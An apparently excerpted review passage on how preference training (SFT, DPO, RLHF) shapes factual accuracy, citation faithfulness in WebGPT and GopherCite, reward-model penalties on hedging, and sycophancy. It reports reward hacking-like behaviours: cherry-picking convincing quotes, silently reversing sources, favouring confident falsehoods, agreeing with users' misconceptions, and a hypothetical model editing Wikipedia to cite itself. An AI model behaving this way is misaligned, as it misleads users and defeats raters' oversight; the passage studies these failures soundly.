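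| Llama 2 70B | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| After SFT and DPO, both modified for accuracy | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Each standard stage added more than twice as many wrong facts as correct ones. SFT added a net 5.8 correct and 13.3 wrong facts per biography, and DPO added another 3.5 correct and 8.2 wrong. About 30% of the net additions at each stage were correct, well below the accuracy of the shorter biographies. A judge who values detail but doesn't check it would see each stage as an improvement. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 72.9% of the time.

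DPO's effect on accuracy was less consistent than the biography results suggest. The share of correct facts rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on factual instructions from another benchmark, but fell from 54.4% to 52.9% on a third set. Accuracy fell more after SFT, but the pretrained model had example biographies in its prompt and the supervised model did not.

A pilot study by Lin and colleagues with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 bears more directly on citations. Giving the pretrained model retrieved documents raised its accuracy on biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained a model on those more accurate biographies and tested it without retrieval. It scored 35.7%, below the 37.9% of a model trained on biographies written without documents. When they used DPO to favour the retrieval-based biographies over the model's own, the model learned to write as if it had sources, and its accuracy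 without them fell to 23.5%.

Using fact checks to choose the preferred answers from the model's own biographies gave 41.6%. The modified version in the table builds on that result. For factual instructions, it uses the pretrained model's own answers in SFT and adds fact-checked pairs to DPO. Its errors fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, and it followed instructions about as well as the standard model.

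### Newer and larger models

The 2024 experiments mostly used models from 2023 or earlier. More recent studies usually find that instruction-tuned models follow text that contradicts what they learned in training less often than their pretrained versions do, but the difference varies with the text. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the pretrained and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the prompt contained one false sentence, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the pretrained models followed it 65–87% of the time and the tuned models 22–37%. When a coherent passage made the same claim with supporting detail, the tuned models followed it 88–99% of the time, almost as often as the pretrained ones.

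These results are fairly reassuring for citation, because rejecting a bare falsehood is often sensible and search results usually come as passages. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a benefit from weaker reliance on context. Adding statements to the prompt lowered pretrained models' performance by 13.5% to 31.9%, but tuned models' performance by only 4.5% to 15.3%. Tuning does not make every model less reliant on context, however. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with contradicting context 18.1% more than the pretrained version.

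Not every study has found the rise and fall during training either. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, followed a 1-billion-parameter Llama through SFT and DPO. On Goyal and colleagues' questions, the model gave the document's answer roughly 80–90% of the time throughout. But SFT made its use of a document depend more on whether the text was short, fluent and worded like the question. Such a model might use an easier page instead of a dense technical source, even though no rater expressed that preference.

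Larger training experiments also suggest that the effect of training depends on the data. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters with more supporting text made them better at using such text, but generally less accurate when it was missing or wrong. The improvement contrasts with the decline on SQuAD, possibly because the paper's specialised documents, on subjects such as law and health, contained more that the models hadn't already learned.

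Some of the apparent loss comes from the chat format. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, asked eight open models to find a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most did worse after instruction tuning, but much of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the markers that label the user's and assistant's turns. Removing them raised the share of key words that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model recovered from 92.1% to 95.8%. The model could still find the text, but it gave less weight to words marked as the user's.

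Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying results for large models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models have learned, and asked 22 model versions to summarise them. The gap in faithfulness between summaries of agreeing and disagreeing documents was 7.2 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points.

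The training stages could be tested separately for one family of open models, Tulu 3. The gap for the 70-billion-parameter version was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 31.2 after direct preference optimization (DPO). On documents about sensitive subjects, the share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without any indication rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A citation attached to such a summary would point to a page that contradicts it.

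Many of these documents contained health misinformation or social prejudice, which safety training discourages models from repeating. The measure also counts refusals and added doubt as unfaithful, so a summary scored as unfaithful isn't always misleading. When the researchers asked open models questions about the documents, the average gap was 30.6 points on sensitive subjects and 9.5 on ordinary facts and mathematics. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared, and models mostly weakened the claims instead.

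Even so, SFT contributes less to this gap than DPO does. When Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, SFT produced 9.7 points of the gap and DPO added 12.1. When they rebuilt the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries of disagreeing documents were the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, got a larger improvement by training on pairs of answers in which the preferred one followed a contradicting document. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the document in 96.9% of decisive cases, up from 44.6%. The gain was smaller on a different kind of test, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 55.8% to 64.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on conflicting documents brought that model to 62.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers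 to ordinary questions made the small model much better at those questions, but it followed contradicting documents only 56.9% of the time.

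## WebGPT and GopherCite

Raters can penalise an unsupported claim only if they notice it, and they are more likely to notice when the answer quotes its source. OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite were among the first large language models trained on people's choices between answers with quotes attached. Raters in both projects were well placed to reward grounded answers over merely fluent ones, because they had the evidence on screen and instructions to judge it.

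### How WebGPT finds its sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives the question, the quotes it has collected, a list of its past actions and part of the page it is on. It replies with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling or quoting. The quote command works only if the words appear on the page, and the browser then saves the extract with the page's title and domain.

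Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command or reaches a limit on actions or quoted text. The model then gets only the question and its saved quotes, and writes a paragraph-length answer that cites those quotes by number.

Almost all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors first answered questions with the same browser, taking about 15 minutes per question, and the model learned to imitate 6,209 of these demonstrations. Contractors also compared 21,548 pairs of answers, taking about 10 minutes per pair. About 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train the reward model, which takes the question, answer and quotes as input.

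Jacob Hilton, who co-led the project, told the science writer Chris Patrick in *Intro to AI Safety Concepts* that a chat version of WebGPT he worked on in early 2022 eventually became ChatGPT.

### What WebGPT's raters judged

The raters did no research of their own. Nakano and colleagues asked them whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, because that is easier to judge than whether a claim is true. In the full procedure, a rater scored the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, compared the two answers on several qualities and then gave an overall verdict. The instructions ranked unsupported information first among the reasons for that verdict, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question at all. Coherence and citation errors shared fourth place out of five. InstructGPT's labellers, by contrast, were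 told to put helpfulness first when producing the training data.

Much of this careful checking was optional, however. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons and could give just the overall verdict in the rest. The researchers used only the verdict in training, and they merged "much better" with "better". A rater who had found five unsupported claims in one answer therefore gave the reward model the same signal as a rater who slightly preferred the other answer's wording.

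Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons. That accuracy measures how well the model predicts the overall verdict, so the result doesn't show whether the extra ratings would have made it better at assessing support.

Some raters also explained their choices in writing. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from experts, such as biologists and economists, who had judged a different set of answers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and WebGPT's raters 20 times. Xu and colleagues conclude that experts pay more attention to facts, but the experts' explanations were about three times as long, so WebGPT's raters mentioned accuracy more often per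 word. These raters generally judged accuracy by checking the supplied quotes, as instructed.

The explanations still give some evidence that raters reward good writing. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow, and WebGPT's raters cited conciseness and specific detail as decisive far more often than the experts did. This may partly be because the quotes supported both answers equally well in many pairs, so raters had to decide on something else.

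The quotes did not make every error visible, either. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, because their labellers found it hard to spot subtle fabrications. WebGPT's errors of this kind were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining its sources, which a reader can catch only by comparing the answer closely with the quotes.

### What optimisation did to WebGPT

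Nakano and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for drifting from the imitation model, and for best-of-n selection, which involves no further training. In best-of-n selection, the model answers the same question n times, browsing afresh each time, and the reward model picks the answer to show.

In WebGPT, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model, as ranked by a reward model, to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those from the imitation model 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 selection was hardly better than selection alone.

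Selection also moved the model's behaviour less. Suppose an answer scores higher than a fraction F of the imitation model's answers to that question. To win, it has to beat n − 1 others, so selection multiplies its probability by n × F^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives the KL divergence from the imitation model:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this is about 3.2. Nakano and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning for the largest model at about 12 on the same scale, so the model had moved nearly four times as far but gained less with raters. They suggest that selection benefits from trying many more websites and judging them in hindsight. The reward model was also trained mainly on outputs from imitation and selection, which may have made it easier to exploit through reinforcement learning.

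The best-of-64 model's answers also beat the contractors' own demonstrations for overall usefulness in 56% of comparisons, while OpenAI described the model's factual accuracy as similar to the contractors'. WebGPT beat the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, but the researchers had removed its citations for that test, so the result doesn't measure how well it cites.

None of these percentages measures whether optimisation improved the citations. A later result suggests that reward models trained on the comparisons learned largely to favour longer answers. The revised version of *WebGPT* announced the release of 19,578 comparisons, and other researchers have since trained models on WebGPT's data. In one such study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), all but about 2% of the rise in reward came from writing longer answers. This is odd, because the raters often said that they liked concise answers.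 A possible explanation is that they also liked specific detail, which tends to make answers longer. However, this result concerns a reward model's scores in a different training run, whereas the 68% came from people's votes.

The best evidence on WebGPT's citations comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*. They took published WebGPT answers to 100 ELI5 questions and gave the documents behind those answers to GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model. Three annotators checked each sentence of the models' answers against the documents. The documents fully supported 95% of WebGPT's sentences, 85% of GPT-3.5's and 61% of Alpaca's.

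So a model trained on human preferences can stay very close to its sources, but it is less clear whether the preferences are the reason. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to fine-tuning with documents in the prompt, which training on the demonstrations alone would have provided. They did not test the imitation model separately. WebGPT had also chosen the documents itself, while the other models had to work with its choices. The documents make a considerable difference. GPT-3.5's figure fell from 85% to 73% when Chen and colleagues instead gave it the documents that WebGPT's human demonstrators had collected.

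### How GopherCite quotes a page

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues describe GopherCite, which they built from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Rather than browsing, GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged, reads long stretches of the resulting pages, and writes a short claim followed by the title of one page and a quote from it. In an example from DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), both models were asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932 and 1980 but wrongly included 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the correct years.

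GopherCite's quotes are verbatim because of a method called constrained sampling. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to probabilities over its whole vocabulary. GopherCite can choose any token while it writes the claim. Once it opens a quote, the software blocks every token that would not continue an exact passage from the supplied pages, until the model closes the quote. Without this constraint, the model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time.

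Constrained sampling rules out invented quotes, but it can't make a quote relevant, so Menick and colleagues relied on human judgement for that. They prompted Gopher with a few examples to produce tens of thousands of candidate answers, rather than paying people to write demonstrations, and asked raters which ones were good. Supervised fine-tuning then used about 5,000 of the answers that passed. GopherCite's supervised model therefore learned from people's judgements about evidence before any reward model was involved.

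### Plausible and supported

GopherCite's raters judged whether each answer was *plausible* and whether it was *supported* before choosing between the answers. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It is supported if the quote alone is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

Menick and colleagues' examples show that an answer can be plausible without being supported, or the reverse. Asked for the date when the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a precise day in March 1977 and quoted lines from the poem that contain no date. The raters judged the answer plausible but not supported. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit to do so, and quoted a page of strawberry trivia containing this claim. That answer was supported but not plausible,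 because it doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

If only one answer passed both tests, raters were instructed to prefer it. If both passed or neither did, raters could choose freely, and the suggested criteria included helpfulness, shorter evidence and more fluent English. Fluency could therefore decide a comparison only in those cases. WebGPT's instructions also gave priority to support, but left raters to weigh it against everything else in their overall verdict.

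Menick and colleagues also screened their raters. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and only 24 agreed with the researchers often enough to stay. Later rounds brought the pool to 113.

The reward model learned to predict which answer raters preferred and whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Training minimised the average of the errors on the two tasks. Plausibility and support shared a single yes-or-no label, so the model never learned to distinguish an irrelevant answer from an unsupported one. But unlike a preference between two answers, the label indicated the quality of each answer by itself.

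Menick and colleagues built about 5,800 of GopherCite's 33,242 training comparisons from FEVER instead of collecting them from raters. FEVER is a dataset of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. Some of these pairs contain the same answer twice, once with a genuine supporting quote and once with random sentences in its place. Both versions are equally fluent, so a reward model can rank them correctly only by using the evidence. This trains it to recognize support without asking raters to be more careful.

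### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual queries that people typed into Google, and from ELI5. Several raters judged each answer, and it counted as good if the majority found it both plausible and supported.

| Version of GopherCite | Good answers, Natural Questions | Good answers, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
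| SFT, one attempt | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (best of 16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

For comparison, raters accepted 83.5% of the human-written answers and evidence that come with Natural Questions.

Optimising against a model of human preferences, whether by selection or by reinforcement learning, made answers with good evidence more common, which is almost the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The effect of selection is far too large to be chance. The gain from reinforcement learning alone is about ten points on each set. With only 115 and 121 questions, either gain could be chance, but it is less likely that both are.

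When the final answer is selected from several attempts, reinforcement learning helps on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues suggest that it makes the model's answers more alike, which leaves less to choose from. The reinforcement learning also used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues noticed one sign of over-optimisation on ELI5, where the reinforcement learning model's chosen answers became less plausible as the number of attempts grew. Under the hypothesis, heavy selection should have protected plausibility.

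Raters judged these answers by much the same standard that the reward model had learned, so the figures show that training met its target but not that the target was right. A separate test suggests how raters judge without that standard. Menick and colleagues merged GopherCite's claims and quotes into ordinary paragraphs and had people compare them with top Reddit answers that included links. They did not ask raters whether the evidence supported the answer, and they told them that convincing answers are better. Raters preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers 42.9% of the time, and their choices often depended on structure rather than content. One rater found it hard to say which answer was more credible when both gave similar information in different words.

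### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues also used the reward model's score to decide when GopherCite should say "I don't know". The system declined to answer whenever its best answer scored below a set minimum. Declining about 30% of the questions raised the share of good answers among the rest to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

Given 100 questions from Natural Questions, the system would produce 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it answered all of them. If it answers only 70, about 63 are good and 7 are bad, so it avoids 13 bad answers but withholds 17 good ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where it avoids 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones.

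The reward model's scores were a better basis for deciding which questions to decline than the probabilities GopherCite assigned to its own answers. This suggests that the reward model had learned something about evidence, since a score based only on polish would have poorly predicted which answers the raters would reject. The result also partly addresses Schulman's worry about guessing. A single preference between two answers never shows when a model should decline, but a reward model trained on many preferences can be used to set a threshold for declining. WebGPT had no such threshold and almost always tried to answer.

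### Supported but false

On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quoted evidence, but only 22.2% were true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

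Only 22.4% of the answers were true, whether or not they were informative. Even if all of those were also plausible and supported, at least 36.9% of all answers were plausible and supported but false. That is more than three in five of the answers that passed GopherCite's own test.

The rating instructions should have prevented some of this, because they told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false. Raters' comments suggest that they often did know. Menick and colleagues think the format pushed people towards a looser reading. Probably no web page explains that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so there is a strong quote for the false answer but none for the true one. When a page does debunk a myth, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite could quote it and answer correctly.

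Gopher without the new training gave true answers 31.0% of the time and true, informative ones 21.2% of the time. Learning to cite therefore left the share of useful true answers about the same and made false answers more common, mostly because the model declined less often. (The test used the supervised model with best-of-16 selection and did not let it decline.)

WebGPT did much better, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. The graders and procedures were different, so the gap between the systems is approximate, but their training is a likely reason for it. WebGPT's raters were told to consider whether a source was trustworthy, and the model could look for a better page. GopherCite's raters were told to assume that Wikipedia was always right, and they did not see a page's address. WebGPT still sometimes failed in the same way, as when one of its answers began by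 confirming that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

TruthfulQA collects questions that invite this failure, so the rate on ordinary questions should be much lower. Geoffrey Irving, one of GopherCite's senior researchers, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he thought supported but false answers were quite infrequent on Natural Questions and ELI5, but that the team had no good estimate. The 80% and 67% therefore measure how often raters accepted the answers, and the share of answers that are true could be lower.

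### The claim comes before the quote

GopherCite writes its claim first and then finds a quote for it. Menick and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities, both of which also depend on the supplied pages:

P(claim and quote | question) = P(claim | question) × P(quote | claim, question)

Writing the claim before the quote is practical, because it lets the researchers supply any claim and have the model look for evidence. But post-rationalisation follows the same order. The choice of quote cannot affect a claim the model has already written, although the page may well have affected it, since the page was in the model's input all along. Menick and colleagues did not run an intervention that would settle whether it did, and they state that their method does nothing to ensure that the quote reflects the model's reason for the claim.

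Filan told Irving more bluntly that the training seems to reward the model for confabulating convincing evidence. Irving replied that the system at least retrieves the page before it answers, and that inventing a reason is no more of a problem for quotes than for any other text a language model writes. He thought that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, should be used to find out where a claim actually came from. The team had not applied it to GopherCite.

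WebGPT collects its quotes before writing the answer, which is better for faithfulness because the quotes are in its input as it writes. It still may not use them, since it may already have learned the answer in pretraining, as in the Berlin example.

### Evidence chosen to persuade

WebGPT and GopherCite are good evidence that preference training can produce well-supported citations if raters have to judge the evidence. The improvement was measured directly for GopherCite. This counts against the claim that human feedback favours fluency whatever raters are asked to do. But both models were rewarded for evidence that convinced raters, and a quote can be genuine, relevant and convincing while giving a misleading picture of what is known.

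Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing, even when these are not a fair sample of the evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems persuasive until one learns that several others failed to replicate it. A rater who sees a quote from the first study has no way of knowing about the others, and the reward model has no information about them either. GopherCite's reward model is not even given the rest of the page that the quote came from.

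Checking the quote more carefully would not help, because it does support the claim. In terms of the earlier worked example, raters may notice every unsupported claim and still have almost no chance of noticing a missing study. Lang and colleagues analysed this situation, in which people judge a system on the part of its work that they can see.

Selection can make a rare fault of this kind common. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model relies on a misleading source in 5% of its attempts at a question, and that the reward model scores those attempts highest. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts relies on such a source is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%, so best-of-64 selection would almost always show the user a misleading answer.

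There is little evidence that this happened in WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues saw an early sign of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they ran a small test of how a question's stance affects the answer. They took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the questions were whether it could really be fake, when it happened and why the government faked it.

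Questions that affirmed a false belief tended to get inaccurate answers more often, for all three sizes of model. With only 20 questions of each kind, a single answer changes a model's score by five points, and the paper calls the result suggestive. The wording of the question had no clear effect on whether the answers endorsed the false belief. All the models rejected these beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models. The test didn't include a model trained only by imitation, so it can't show whether human feedback made WebGPT more or less likely to agree with the view expressed in a question.

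The argument for expecting cherry-picking therefore rests mainly on the incentive. Nakano and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and questions more subjective, since a more capable model can better predict what will convince a rater. Both teams hoped debate would help. In a debate, a second model looks for evidence against the answer, so the rater would hear about the failed replications. Irving described GopherCite's single quotes as a building block for such a system, but neither WebGPT nor GopherCite included an opposing model.

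Users are less able than the raters to judge answers, because they aren't paid to spend ten minutes on a comparison. Although WebGPT makes false statements less often than GPT-3, Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make its answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on them too much. Ding and colleagues later found that even random links raise trust, which suggests that the concern was justified.

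Nakano and colleagues also considered a more extreme way to satisfy a rater. A model that could fill in web forms might edit a Wikipedia article and then quote its own edit. WebGPT could not do this because it could only send searches and follow existing links. But if a model with more access happened to try it, reinforcement learning would probably encourage the behavior, because the quote would be verbatim, the source would look reliable and the quote would fully support the claim.

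## Reward models and confident wording

Raters for WebGPT and GopherCite were shown quotes and told to judge them. Raters for ordinary chat models usually get neither quotes nor such instructions, so a reward model trained on their choices reflects whatever they happened to notice. Changing the tone of an answer is a convenient way to test what the model learned, because researchers can make the answer sound more or less certain without changing the facts.

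A reward model that penalises "may" encourages claims that the cited pages don't support. If a page reports that a drug may lower blood pressure, an answer that says the drug lowers blood pressure reads better, but the page doesn't support it.

### The penalty for hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common openings. Some openings were plain ("It's"), some emphatic ("I'm 100% certain it's") and some hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"). Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those gaps would mean that people choose a plain reply over an emphatic one about 96% of the time, and an emphatic reply over a hedged one about 94% of the time.

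The comparisons the reward model learned from show a much weaker preference. The raters were biased against hedging but did not favour emphasis. The comparisons came from four datasets, including the WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. One of the four is synthetic, so people did not make all the choices. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and emphatic expressions in 2.72% and 2.95%. Hedged texts were chosen 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones, while plain texts were chosen 9% more often than emphatic ones.

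A preference of 54 to 46 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.16, but the reward model scored emphatic replies 2.68 points higher than hedged ones. This is probably partly because many things besides hedging influence a rater reading a long text, whereas the test replies differed in little else. The reward model may also have generalised badly from long texts to very short ones. So the test shows a strong bias in the reward model, but the raters may not be responsible for all of it.

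Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic expressions, while the version trained with RLHF used more emphatic expressions. Llama 2's chat models also leaned more towards certainty than its pretrained models. These results fit the idea that human feedback rewards confident wording, but the GPT-3 versions may have differed in other ways besides RLHF. Of nine chat models, six used significantly more emphatic expressions than hedges, but the smallest Llama 2 and Claude Instant hedged more.

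When the prompt contained just the question, the chat models expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers. Training against this reward model should produce that result, since plain statements scored highest. But readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment with 25 people and questions about obscure capitals, participants relied on answers with plain or emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge. Penalizing hedges is therefore enough to make a model sound confident, even if emphasis isn't rewarded.

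Confident wrong answers had lasting effects. In a 50-round version of the game, participants learned after each round whether they had decided well. One group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Its accuracy was 76% in the rounds with unreliable wording and only 86% in the rounds with reliable wording. Another group instead saw five correct answers with needless hedges, and its accuracy in the rounds with reliable wording was 98%.

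### How tone hides errors from raters

Confident wording can also bias the comparisons themselves by making errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues tested this in 2023 by instructing five models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. These included a cautious tone, uncertain as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and an assertive tone, authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers who had not seen the instructions marked errors in the outputs. The researchers then checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

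| Tone requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated the prompt, crowdworkers | Misstated the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Assertive text contained about twice as many factual errors as cautious text, but the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many in it. Even if every error they marked was real, they found only about 9% of the factual errors in assertive text, compared with up to 57% in cautious text. Misstating the prompt, the error type closest to a grounding failure, followed the same pattern. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they were not just giving a quick overall verdict.

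Detection in assertive text was far below the 43% that the plainer, well-sourced answer needed to win in the earlier invented example. The true rates are rough, however, because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs for each tone, and they knew what they were testing. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. (The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% under the cautious instruction.)

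Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.68, between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality, though this may be because better answers sounded more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

### Persuasive false answers

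Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a harder case, in which the false answer was as convincing as they could make it. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. A reply could correct the user, correct the user and explain why, or agree persuasively. For the persuasive reply, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

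The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored false replies that agreed with a misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence of how the model treats truth, because the false replies gave reasons and the corrections did not. Corrections that included an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the false replies still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained corrections over the false replies, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

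The reward model could select true replies better than its ordinary scores suggest. It did so when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. Using the ordinary version to select replies also reduced sycophancy, but not by enough. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply it picked from 4,096 written by a model told to agree was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

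Sharma and colleagues also looked for the source of the problem in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a regression used those labels to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also raised a reply's chances of being preferred, and no single feature changed those chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

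*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often came where the user deserved agreement. People's choices can therefore teach a reward model to agree with users in some situations, but they don't uniformly teach it to flatter.

### Hedging and current reward models

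These experiments used models from 2023. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model alongside four much stronger ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The questions came from four benchmarks with known answers, such as school mathematics and general-knowledge exams. The models scored each answer with and without a hedge like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

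Adding a hedge to the correct answer made the OpenAssistant model 9.4 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one. For the newer models, the drop was 22.6 to 30.6 points. The difference is partly because the OpenAssistant model was often close to guessing and had less accuracy to lose. Even so, on the general-knowledge exam, the newer models chose a hedged correct answer over a flatly stated wrong one only 31–57% of the time.

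The newer models usually scored the direct version of a wrong answer higher than the hedged version, so their preference for directness was not limited to correct answers, where it would be reasonable. The main exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on one of the four benchmarks.

The bias turned out to be fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues took the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes the score, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation h with

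h − (p · h) p

which deletes the part of h that lies along p. The penalty for hedging fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points across the five models, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. After the change, the models still tended to score direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly, and mostly scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Most of the original penalty was therefore not helping them pick better answers.

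Other surface biases have changed more since 2023. The OpenAssistant model picked correct mathematics answers over wrong ones 49.5% of the time when the correct answers were concise, and 83.7% when another model had padded them. The newer models were more accurate when the correct answers were concise (75–85%) than when they were padded (56–71%). Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. So reward models don't always favour more elaborate text, and developers can change a bias once they look for it. Agreement with users has been harder to fix. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured that answer 24–63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise ranked correctly, and deleting a single direction didn't fix this without side effects.

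### When confidence is good evidence

Some preference for confident answers is justified, because models tend to sound surer when they are right. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to express their certainty on multiple-choice exam questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones and the 25% expected from guessing.

Suppose that an emphatic answer and a hedged answer to the same question are right with those probabilities, independently of each other. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the emphatic one is

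(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.47 × 0.32) ≈ 0.71

A rater with no way to check the facts should therefore choose the emphatic answer. But odds of 71 to 29 justify a score gap of only about 0.9, and the OpenAssistant model's gap was 2.68. On this rough calculation, accuracy accounts for about a third of the gap. Plain replies must lead emphatic ones for a different reason, perhaps because people find it odd when someone claims to be 100% certain.

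Fein and colleagues found a similar mixture. They attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. The correlation between the preferred label and correctness was 0.35 at best, and below 0.1 for two of the five models.

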